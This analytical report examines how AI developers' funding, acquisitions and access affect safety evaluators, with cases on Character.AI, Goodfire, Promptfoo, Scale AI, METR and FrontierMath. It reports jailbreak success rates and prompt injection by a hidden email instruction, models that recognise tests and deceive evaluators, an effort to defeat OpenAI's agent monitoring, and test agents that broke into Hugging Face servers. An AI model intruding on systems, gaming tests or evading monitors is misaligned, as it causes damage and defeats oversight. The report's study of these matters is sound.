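The Tech Justice Law Project, which supported Garcia's suit, thought claims could be brought against companies that "provide funds and digital infrastructure" for harmful products. The order supports such claims over infrastructure, but the court did not consider whether providing funds alone would be enough. A venture firm that only held shares would face much less legal risk than Google did.

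Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. Its spokesperson said the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google also said it had no ownership stake in the startup, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. That statement described Google's position in 2025, after it had given up the note it received in 2023.

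### How the cases ended

No court decided whether Google was responsible. In January 2026, Google, Character.AI and the founders agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agreement as "in principle". The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

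The settlement terms were not available when the companies settled, so it is unclear how much Google paid, if anything, or whether it made any safety commitments. A trial could have revealed what Google's staff knew about the app when they agreed to supply the computing power. Conway's order refusing to dismiss the case is still a useful guide to the arguments, but it does not bind other courts.

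### What made Character.AI change its product?

Character.AI changed its product several times during these events. Garcia's complaint is the source for the change in age rating, and the company's announcements are the source for the others.

| Date | Change | What had recently happened |
|---|---|---|
| By August 2024 | End of the app's rating as suitable from age 12 | Google's licence-and-hire deal, announced on 2 August |
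| October 2024 | New limits on content for under-18s and a notice after an hour's use | Garcia's suit |
| December 2024 | A separate, more cautious model for teenagers | A second suit, and an investigation by Texas's attorney general |
| March 2025 | Weekly reports for parents on their children's use | The company's promise of parental controls in December |
| November 2025 | No open-ended chat for under-18s | An FTC inquiry, a Senate hearing and a new California law on companion chatbots |

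Of the changes, only the new age rating fits the timing of Google's involvement better than the timing of the lawsuits. Google might have asked for it while negotiating the licence, or the startup might have made it on its own to prepare for closer scrutiny. No public evidence supports either explanation.

The later changes came soon after lawsuits and official inquiries. After Conway's ruling, a Character.AI spokesperson pointed to the safety updates the company had made since news of Garcia's suit, Futurism reported. When the company announced the end of open-ended chat for teenagers, it cited news reports and questions from regulators, but not Google. Because open-ended chat was its main product, this was also its costliest change, and it came when government pressure was strongest.

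It is much harder to separate the effects of the suits from those of the publicity and the regulators. Garcia also testified to the Senate in September 2025 and objected to chatbots that build "a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). Her lawsuit attracted press coverage and led to her testimony, so some of the regulators' influence may have begun with the suit. Google could also have pressured Character.AI privately, since Google was a defendant in the same case and had its own reputation to protect.

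### Would liability make backers demand more safety?

A backer that may have to pay for a startup's mistakes should have a reason to prevent them. But it could also choose to learn as little as possible about the startup, so that nobody can blame it. Merger rules already give large companies a reason to avoid close involvement with startups.

Suppose a developer backs the imaginary startup that drafts doctors' notes. The software has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident with $100 million in damages. If the developer insists on safety tests and reads the results, that chance falls to 6 per cent. But a court would then be more likely to find that the developer knew about the danger, so the chance that the developer has to pay after an accident rises from 10 to 30 per cent.

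| The backer's choice | Chance of an accident | Chance it must pay after an accident | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its distance | 10% | 10% | $1 million |
| Insist on tests | 6% | 30% | $1.8 million |

The tests prevent four accidents in every hundred such cases, but a backer concerned only with its legal costs would avoid them. If courts were just as likely to make a distant backer pay as one that insists on tests, keeping its distance would cost the backer $3 million, and insisting on tests would be cheaper. With these invented numbers, insisting on tests becomes cheaper once a distant backer has more than an 18 per cent chance of having to pay.

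The two legal theories against Google would affect this choice differently. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge, so a backer is legally safer if it never reads a startup's test results. The theory could even discourage a large developer from studying its own models, because Google's internal research on LaMDA became evidence against it. Strict product liability holds a maker responsible for a defect even if the maker didn't know about it, so a supplier facing that kind of claim has more reason to find the defect first.

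But the component theory may also discourage developers from giving startups hands-on help with safety. A company is more exposed to liability if it helps build its technology into the product, which a developer may be doing when it lends a startup an engineer. If the engineer makes the product safer, a defect that leads to a lawsuit is less likely, but the developer's lawyers may still prefer to send a manual instead of an engineer.

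Backers may fear liability more than the law justifies. Courts rarely make shareholders pay for a company's wrongs. According to Conway, Florida courts do so only when a shareholder completely dominates the company and causes harm by using it for an improper purpose. A right to receive a summary of safety tests gives a backer far less control than that. A backer is at greater risk if it reads about a serious failure and keeps supplying the computing or the model. Liability therefore gives a backer good reason not to ask about safety unless it is prepared to act on the answer.

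A developer that supplies a customised model and dedicated chips is more exposed to liability than one that gives thousands of startups the same standard credits, because courts are reluctant to treat routine services as substantial help. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore likely to matter most in large, closely managed partnerships. It probably gives backers little reason to check on a small startup with $25,000 in credits.

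## What happens when a large developer funds or buys a safety company?

A startup can buy some of its safety work from specialists. The imaginary doctors'-notes company could use another firm's testing software, and a model developer can hire outsiders to study what happens inside its model. Large AI developers have begun to invest in such specialists, and OpenAI has bought one. These deals could spread safety practices quickly, because a specialist passes its methods on to every customer. They could also reduce the number of testers that no large developer owns.

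| Date | Investor or buyer | Company | Sum and share | What it did | Customers before | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Anthropic, with others | Goodfire | $50 million round, of which Anthropic reportedly paid $1 million | Tools for studying the inside of models | Research partners such as the Arc Institute | Independent, and assessing OpenAI's models from November 2026 |
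| June 2025 | Meta | Scale AI | $14.3 billion for 49 per cent, without votes | Labelled data for training models | Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI, Meta, the US government | OpenAI phased out its work, and Google reportedly planned to leave |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Whole company, price undisclosed | Software for testing AI products | Over a quarter of the Fortune 500 | Open to all, and planned as part of an OpenAI platform |

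Scale AI is mainly a data supplier, so it is only loosely a safety company. But it worked for several competing developers at once and saw confidential material from each, as testers often do.

### What supporters and critics expect

Supporters of these deals argue that large developers are well placed to fund safety companies. Research on models' internal workings may take years to produce something customers will pay for, and a developer that does similar research can judge its promise better than most venture firms can. The developer can also let the company inspect a model's internal workings and try the model before release. Without that permission, outsiders can usually only send questions to a released model. A developer that builds a safety tool into a popular product also brings it to customers who would not have looked for one.

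Critics expect the developer's competitors to stop sharing data with a safety company that the developer partly owns. They also worry that the safety company will keep quiet about the developer's failures. If developers buy enough of these companies, most people who know how to test AI models will work for the developers whose models need testing.

### Goodfire and its small investor

Goodfire works on mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by tracing the calculations inside it. Less than a year after its founding, it raised $50 million from a group led by Menlo Ventures. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the other investors.

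Accounts of Anthropic's part in Goodfire's $50 million Series A differ. AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* reported that Anthropic invested $1 million through the Anthology Fund, while Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* described the investment as Anthropic's first direct one in another company. If the $1 million figure is right, Anthropic supplied 2 per cent of the round and bought less than 2 per cent of Goodfire.

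Anthropic's $1 million investment in Goodfire is weak support for the argument about money, since Goodfire could surely have raised that amount elsewhere. Anthropic's name may have helped Goodfire more than its money. Menlo, which owns shares in Anthropic, led the round and took a board seat, so it had far more say in Goodfire than Anthropic did.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable, and his company already had a team working on it. A month earlier, when Anthropic raised $3.5 billion, it had listed this research among the uses for the money, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*. The stake in Goodfire therefore looks like a cheap second investment in research Anthropic was already funding.

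Signs of special access are harder to find. Goodfire announced that it planned to collaborate with leading model developers but did not name them. Neither company seems to have announced that Anthropic gave Goodfire access to Claude's internal workings. The one early partner quoted in the announcement, the Arc Institute, had used Goodfire's tools on a DNA model.

Goodfire has published steadily since the investment. Its work in early 2026 included a method for reducing a model's false statements, a search for signs of Alzheimer's disease and a study of whether models' written reasoning is partly for show. In October 2026 its researcher Nick Cammarata published a 26,000-word post arguing that models may be much easier to understand than most researchers believe. In one example, a neuron (a small unit of calculation) in an early image-recognition model responded to both cats and cars for no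 apparent reason, but he concluded that it was detecting a V shape common to both.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes sharp disagreement among researchers about the post. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings are understood by anyone. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes a test from a second Goodfire post, in which removing the weakest 92 per cent of a language model's neuron activations raised its error measure by only 2.9 per cent. The same commentator pointed out that nobody outside the large developers can tell whether the results hold for their private models.

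These posts are relevant to Goodfire's independence because they conflict with some of its investor's best-known work. Anthropic's researchers had argued in 2022 and 2023 that single neurons are often a poor guide to what a model is doing. But a scientific disagreement is much less awkward for Anthropic than a report that Claude is unsafe, and Goodfire may never have had the access it would need to write such a report.

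### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

The prediction that competitors would stay away from Goodfire has so far been wrong. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company.

OpenAI's protocols for the programme provide for a secure environment on its premises. An assessor working on OpenAI's computers can learn a lot but would find it harder to take a model's secrets away, which may explain why OpenAI could accept a company part-owned by Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of all four assessors but argued that the programme fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers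 worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire. Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with the startup several times during the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. A companion piece, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, reported that they discussed a purchase or a partnership and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

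A possible buyer may have more influence over Goodfire than Anthropic does, because Anthropic can offer or withhold little that Goodfire needs. If Goodfire's owners think OpenAI might still pay more than $5 billion for the company, they have a strong reason not to let Goodfire's assessors embarrass OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which would help if they apply to takeover talks as well as job changes.

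### How much of the Anthology Fund goes to safety?

Goodfire was one of the Anthology Fund's first investments and the first to raise a Series A, typically a startup's first large funding round. "Trust and safety tooling" is one of the fund's five areas of interest, so if its companies were spread evenly across them, about a fifth would be in that area.

The actual share seems to be much smaller. Menlo announced the first 18 companies in December 2024, chosen from thousands of applications (Chowdhry, 2024, *Menlo Ventures Reveals Cohort Backed By $100 Million Anthology Fund*). By August 2025 the portfolio had more than 30 (Menlo Ventures, *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund*). Menlo Ventures' *Q3 2025 Anthology Fund Update* named eight companies that had gone on to greater success. Of these, only Goodfire mainly sells a way to make AI safer or easier to understand. The others include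 a dictation app, a drug-discovery company and OpenRouter, which connects customers to many developers' models.

If Goodfire were the only safety company in the fund, the share would be about 3 per cent. The real figure could be higher, because a list of successes might not yet include young safety companies, such as one selling content filters. Menlo also reported that Anthology companies reach later funding rounds at two to three times the rate of others, though this may be due more to how well Menlo picks companies than to what the fund does for them.

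### Promptfoo before and after OpenAI

Promptfoo makes software that automatically attacks an AI product to find its weaknesses. For instance, a developer can use it to check whether a hidden instruction in an email will trick an AI assistant into revealing private data. The company started in 2024, and by March 2026 it had 23 employees and about 130,000 monthly users.

Before the sale, Promptfoo also published tests of other companies' models. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 at about 10 a.m. on 11 December 2025, and Promptfoo had its first critical finding by 10:29. *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025) reported that plain harmful requests succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time. Requests that used techniques for getting round the model's rules succeeded 61 per cent of the time in a single message and 78.5 per cent over a longer conversation. This was a quick test aimed at weak spots rather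 than a full review, but it warned customers on the day of release.

Three months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company and would build its technology into Frontier, a platform on which businesses create and manage AI agents. The price was not public, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised existing users in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the software would stay open source, the team would keep serving customers and the tool would still support many companies' models.

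The public record since then supports the promises about the code. Promptfoo still publishes it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy and change it. The project's page advertises comparisons of GPT, Claude, Gemini and other models, and describes the software as "Used by OpenAI and Anthropic". The number of recorded changes rose from 8,187 to 8,699 between two copies of the page from after the sale, so people were still working on the code. OpenAI could keep future features for Frontier, but it cannot take back the versions it has already released.

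In June 2026, OpenAI also told developers that it was closing Evals, its existing testing product, and recommended Promptfoo instead (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Evaluate external models*, Evals could test models from Google and Anthropic as well as OpenAI's. Promptfoo can too, so customers lost an online dashboard but can still compare competitors' models, using software that runs on their own computers.

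These changes are good evidence for the supporters' argument about distribution, since a business that builds an agent on Frontier may soon have security tests built in. But the planned tests check for manipulation, data leaks, misuse of tools and policy breaches, rather than mistakes such as an invented drug in a doctor's note.

Promptfoo seems to have stopped publicly criticizing models. Its blog carried 45 posts in 2025, including two pieces on DeepSeek and guides to attacking Claude, GPT and Gemini. As of August 2026, it had carried five posts that year, none of which assessed a new model. The latest was dated 12 March, three days after the company's sale was announced.

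That fits the prediction that critical results go unpublished, but there are other explanations. The blog had slowed before the announcement, from five posts in December 2025 to one in the next two months. The staff may have been busy with the sale and then with Frontier, or may now publish under OpenAI's name. They also stopped writing about other developers' models, so OpenAI did not simply silence criticism of its own models. Whatever the reason, customers lost a source of quick outside tests.

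Open code makes up for part of that loss. Anyone willing to take the time can still run Promptfoo against a new OpenAI model and publish the results, and OpenAI cannot stop them by controlling the software. But as the tool's owner, OpenAI decides which attacks to add first, and it has less reason than an independent company to quickly add one that works especially well against its own models. Users who noticed a gap could write the missing attack themselves.

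### Scale AI's customers leave

Scale AI pays people, some of them scientists and historians with advanced degrees, to label and correct the data that developers use to train models. A single complex annotation can cost up to $100, according to Verdict. A developer's orders can reveal its plans. If it asks for thousands of corrected chemistry answers, the supplier can guess that its next model was weak at chemistry and that it is trying to fix this.

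Fortune (2025) reported that Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI for $14.3 billion in June 2025. According to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), the shares carried no votes and valued Scale at more than $29 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on Meta's most advanced AI but kept his seat on Scale's board. Scale planned to keep operating as an independent business.

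Meta's lack of voting rights in Scale did little to reassure its competitors. Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and cited in Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). Verdict reported that Microsoft and xAI were also considering leaving. The competitors were worried mainly about what Meta might learn, rather than its influence over Scale's decisions. Meta could still get information from Scale's former chief executive, who works at Meta and attends Scale's board meetings.

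OpenAI's exit from Scale is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had already cut its reliance on the company months before Meta's deal. OpenAI's finance chief first indicated that it would stay, but within days it was reported to be phasing out the work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta* reported that Meta's investment did not influence the decision.

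Meta's competitors could also switch to other suppliers. Brendan Foody, chief executive of Scale's rival Mercor, described a "huge influx" of demand from customers leaving Scale, though he had an obvious interest in giving that impression. Mercor was also in the Anthology Fund's first group of companies, so a developer that left Scale to avoid Meta might end up with a supplier that had received Anthropic's credits. Credits give Anthropic much less chance to learn about Mercor's customers than shares or a board seat would.

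Verdict reported that the US government and makers of self-driving cars were expected to stay with Scale. They don't compete with Meta to build leading models, so they had little to fear from a leak. The Scale case therefore supports the critics' prediction about competitors' data, and Google's reported plan is the clearest example.

The deal's effect on Scale's public tests of models is less certain, because news coverage was about its data contracts. Competitors could not easily have stopped Scale from testing their released models, since anyone with an account can do so. But they could have refused it early access, and readers could reasonably have trusted its rankings less when Meta's models were included.

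### How much does the size of the stake matter?

Meta's purchase of 49 per cent of Scale worried competitors far more than OpenAI's purchase of all of Promptfoo seems to have. The data each company handles explains the difference better than the size of the stake does. Promptfoo's tests run on the customer's own computers, so a competitor can use them without sending its prompts to OpenAI. Scale had to see its customers' work to do its job. Goodfire needs to access a model's internals, but OpenAI can require it to do that work on OpenAI's premises.

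Competitors may leave a supplier even when a leak is unlikely. Suppose a developer saves $2 million a year by using the supplier instead of the next-best one, and a leak of its plans would cost it $200 million. The developer should leave if it thinks the yearly chance of a leak is above 1 per cent, so a promise of confidentiality would have to be extremely convincing to keep it. Staying might be worth a larger risk if no other supplier could find a dangerous flaw.

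The size of a stake matters more for whether a tester publishes bad news. In a hypothetical case, a tester finds a serious flaw in a developer's model. Publishing the result would earn the tester $2 million in profit from customers who value its honesty, and cost the developer $20 million in profit.

| Developer's share of the tester | Its gain through the tester | Its own loss | Net result for the developer |
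|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $20 million | −$20 million |
| 2% | $40,000 | $20 million | −$19.96 million |
| 49% | $980,000 | $20 million | −$19.02 million |
| 100% | $2 million | $20 million | −$18 million |

The developer prefers that the tester not publish in every row, even where it owns no shares. A larger stake barely changes that preference, but it does affect whether the developer can enforce it. An investor with 2 per cent can complain, but the tester's managers can ignore it for the sake of the other shareholders. A developer that owns the whole company can tell the employees not to publish. If the developer owns 49 per cent but has no votes, its control depends on other ties, such as who sits on the board and how much of the tester's revenue it provides.

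When the flaw is in a competitor's model, an owner has the opposite incentive. It may gain sales from the report, so it has good reason to publish quickly and to choose tests on which the competitor does badly. A developer-owned tester's findings therefore deserve the most caution when they praise its owner's models or criticise a competitor's. The tests may be sound, but the owner can decide which results appear.

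A takeover can still improve safety within the developer. Employees can usually examine models earlier and more closely than outsiders, and may persuade their colleagues to fix a flaw that the public never hears about. Promptfoo's founders cited access to OpenAI's research as one reason for selling. A small stake leaves the tester free to speak but, judging by Goodfire, does not necessarily give it access to the investor's models. Goodfire gained access to OpenAI through an assessment agreement, without OpenAI owning any of the company. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire that summer, Goodfire's researchers might have seen more of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI would have had three outside assessors in November instead of four.

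## Can evaluators that rely on a developer's credits and access stay independent?

METR is a nonprofit funded by donations, but it needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and developers give it free use of their models. An evaluator in this position may soften its criticism or choose easier questions for fear of losing access. This could affect much more than one report, because companies copy evaluators' methods. METR helped develop the idea of tying a developer's safeguards to what its models can do, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it.

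### What an evaluator needs from a developer

Anyone with an account can question a released model. But a model that can deceive people and recognize a test might behave well during the test and differently afterwards (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo Research, which evaluates models for this kind of deception, therefore wants outside evaluators to have white-box access, meaning they can examine and alter the calculations inside a model.

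An evaluator investigating an accident needs even more from the developer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators should have, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved. Only the developer can provide these, so the developer decides which model the evaluator sees, when and for how long. If access begins three days before a launch, the evaluator will run only the quick tests, even if nobody at the developer meant to influence the result.

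Credits affect how many tests an evaluator can afford and which models it tests most. An evaluator that can use one developer's models for free but has to pay a lot for a competitor's will probably learn more about the first developer's models. An evaluator that has seen confidential material usually has to let the developer check its report before getting permission to publish. Some evaluators also charge fees, and they would not want to lose a developer that pays for a test each quarter.

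The developers see outside testing as a supplement to their own. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm their safety claims, add independent methods and fill gaps in expertise. Under that approach, the developer decides when an outside assessment is appropriate.

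METR's record suggests that access affects which models get a detailed report. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with the developer, all about OpenAI or Anthropic models. It wrote the other three, about Chinese models, without any company's involvement. The list understates what METR tests, because its research also measures other companies' models. But a developer that cooperates gives outsiders more chances to find fault with it than one that refuses them access.

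### METR's rules on money

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and takes no payment for its assessments. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. If it can't avoid a conflict of interest, it promises to disclose the conflict in the relevant report. It does accept free use of developers' models, which it calls "significant free tokens".

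The rule on employees' donations used to be looser. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. She also listed free access to models among METR's conflicting incentives. The stricter rule makes sense because many employees own shares in their company. A donor with $5 million of Anthropic shares could lose more from a damaging report than they would ever give METR.

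METR has enough money to be strict with developers that give it free credits. Its *Updates* page lists commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR's largest recent investigation used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, less than 0.6 per cent of that sum. METR could have paid for those credits itself, though the free tokens it uses across all its research are presumably worth much more. For an evaluator with three employees, $400,000 might be the whole year's budget, and the company offering the credits would have far more influence.

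METR's funding rules address its financial dependence on developers, which is the easiest part of its dependence to replace. Donations can replace developers' money, but they can't buy access to an unreleased model or to a developer's internal records.

### What OpenAI controlled in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited METR to investigate what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail, which makes it a good case for studying how access shapes a report.

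Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July. Their review did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore describe what the agents did but not judge how well OpenAI had responded.

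OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. For example, it allowed only 30 quotations from the agents' recorded reasoning, although METR's private report to the company had more than 100. The public version opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. This lets METR warn readers about an important cut even if it can't reveal what was removed.

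METR's investigators wrote in a footnote that they knew their report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They said this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI had not paid them, and the footnote doesn't mention any threat. METR's desire for future access for itself and others was enough to affect some of its decisions, but readers can't tell which ones or how much they changed.

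METR also got more evidence through the same relationship. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited the investigators back after METR's first report raised questions about how the company had assembled the data. They returned a third time after their second report described gaps in the data, and OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts. A developer that wants the public to believe a report has a reason to fix the weaknesses an evaluator is about to mention.

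METR has also criticised a developer that gives it access. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) replied, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It found that Anthropic had put too much weight on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR published its original review alongside a version covering Anthropic's expected corrections, and recommended that people read the original.

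METR does not seem to have lost access because of that criticism, since it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release in September 2026. But the criticism was fairly safe to make, because METR agreed, on other evidence, that the risk was very low, and so Anthropic had no reason to delay a product. There is no public case of METR telling a developer that a model was too dangerous to release and the developer releasing it anyway. Such a case would be a much harder test of METR's independence and of the developer's willingness to keep inviting it.

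Some of METR's limits apply even when its findings are favorable. Its review of Anthropic drew on unpublished material, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave such evidence out of the public report. Under METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff may comment on developers only from public information. They refer to unreleased models by code names such as "playful-panda", and METR warns them that even denying they have access to a model can reveal something.

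These precautions protect secrets that developers have good reason to keep, but an evaluator with inside knowledge may have to say less in public than a critic who has none. For example, a METR employee who knows from confidential work that a company's public claim is misleading can't simply correct it.

### The FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, relied on OpenAI for money as well as cooperation. Its FrontierMath benchmark tests AI models on very hard mathematics problems. The benchmark measures ability rather than safety, but people use such measurements to judge how quickly dangerous abilities might arrive. On its *Support us* page, Epoch AI says it provides trustworthy evidence and does no lobbying, so a hidden conflict of interest could badly damage its credibility.

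After the investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, OpenAI commissioned 300 math problems from Epoch AI for the FrontierMath benchmark. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing its involvement, according to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but did not receive it in time, and the first version of its paper did not mention OpenAI. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was funding the work, although the contract would have let Epoch tell them.

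In December 2024 OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and reported that it had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Shortly before this announcement, OpenAI gave Epoch permission to disclose their partnership, and Epoch then updated the paper to do so. Epoch still did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

That came out in January 2025, after a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the organisation should have insisted on being open with its contributors, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before it announced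 o3's score. OpenAI said it had not used them to guide the model's development.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test even if it never trains on it. Suppose it has ten equally good versions of a model, each of which solves 25 per cent of 300 problems on average. By luck alone, the best of the ten will typically score about 29 per cent. If the developer picks that version and announces its score, it will slightly exaggerate the model's ability, perhaps without realising it.

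Epoch AI dealt with this by setting aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. It was still finishing that set when it published its explanation, so the set could not serve as a complete check when OpenAI announced o3. A set of 50 problems is also too small to detect anything but a large exaggeration. If a model scored 25 per cent on the other 250 problems, its score on the 50 would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

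The deal let Epoch test any company's model and publish the results. In April 2025 it tested the public release of o3 and got a score of about 10 per cent, far below the one OpenAI had announced. The two tests used different sets of problems, and OpenAI had probably tested a different version of the model with more computing power, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's score was wrong. Still, OpenAI's funding did not stop Epoch from publishing an unflattering result.

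OpenAI's ownership still let it study the test in a way that Google and Anthropic could not, because Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose sponsors publicly. It also accepted another commission from OpenAI for harder problems. An evaluator could avoid much of the trouble over disclosure by refusing any contract that lets a sponsor keep its name secret.

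### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An outside evaluator learns a great deal from the developer's employees, who know where the records are and which results looked strange. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that involved contact with the evaluator METR.

OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR about the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details.

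Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers said in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

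Both accounts leave out exactly what the researchers shared, which is the most important fact. If Korbak gave METR trade secrets that OpenAI had decided to withhold, many companies would have dismissed him. But if he answered questions that METR needed to ask, OpenAI punished him for making its own investigation work. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

The dismissals could affect other employees in either case. The researchers argued that OpenAI's messages about them had discouraged open disagreement about safety. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported the company's response to the claim that safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns. An engineer who is unsure whether they may answer a question can stay silent, and METR would not know what it had missed. OpenAI could reduce this effect by giving staff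 and evaluators the same written list of what they may discuss.

METR kept its formal access to OpenAI after the dismissals. On 22 October, less than two weeks after news of them, METR published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The attempt found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. In November, OpenAI also chose METR as one of its four embedded assessors. But much of the October work may have happened before the dismissals, and a company can keep inviting evaluators while its employees tell them less.

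### What drug trials can and cannot teach

Medicine has much better evidence on whether sponsors affect results. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Industry-funded studies were 27 per cent more likely to find that the product worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if 50 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 industry-funded studies would.

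Poor methods did not explain the gap, since the industry-funded studies were, if anything, more likely to have kept patients and doctors from knowing who was receiving which treatment. The bias may have come from earlier decisions, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one, or from leaving disappointing results unpublished. Evaluators of AI could make similar mistakes even if they run every test correctly. A careful test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks does not measure whether it adds invented drugs to a doctor's notes, and evaluators may choose between the two tests based on which one the developer offered to support.

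The Cochrane figures don't show how biased AI evaluators are. Drug companies often design and pay for the trials of their own products, but METR takes no payment. Other researchers can repeat a test on a released AI model in days, while repeating a drug trial can take years. Companies may also mainly fund trials of drugs they already expect to work, which would explain part of the gap. The review had too little evidence to determine whether industry funding affected findings about harms, which are the closest medical equivalent to AI safety test results.

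### Pooling the money

If several developers pay into one fund and someone else spends the money, an evaluator has less reason to please any one of them. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund of this kind. It argues that philanthropy is too small and unpredictable to pay for all the testing AI will need, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum convene its founding members to provide the initial funding.

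In 2023 the Forum's members and several philanthropic donors announced a pooled AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside research. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran it at first, with an advisory committee that included independent experts and people from AI companies. The Forum took over after Meridian closed. Pooling still stops one developer from choosing its own assessor in private, but this fund no longer has an outside manager between the developers and the researchers.

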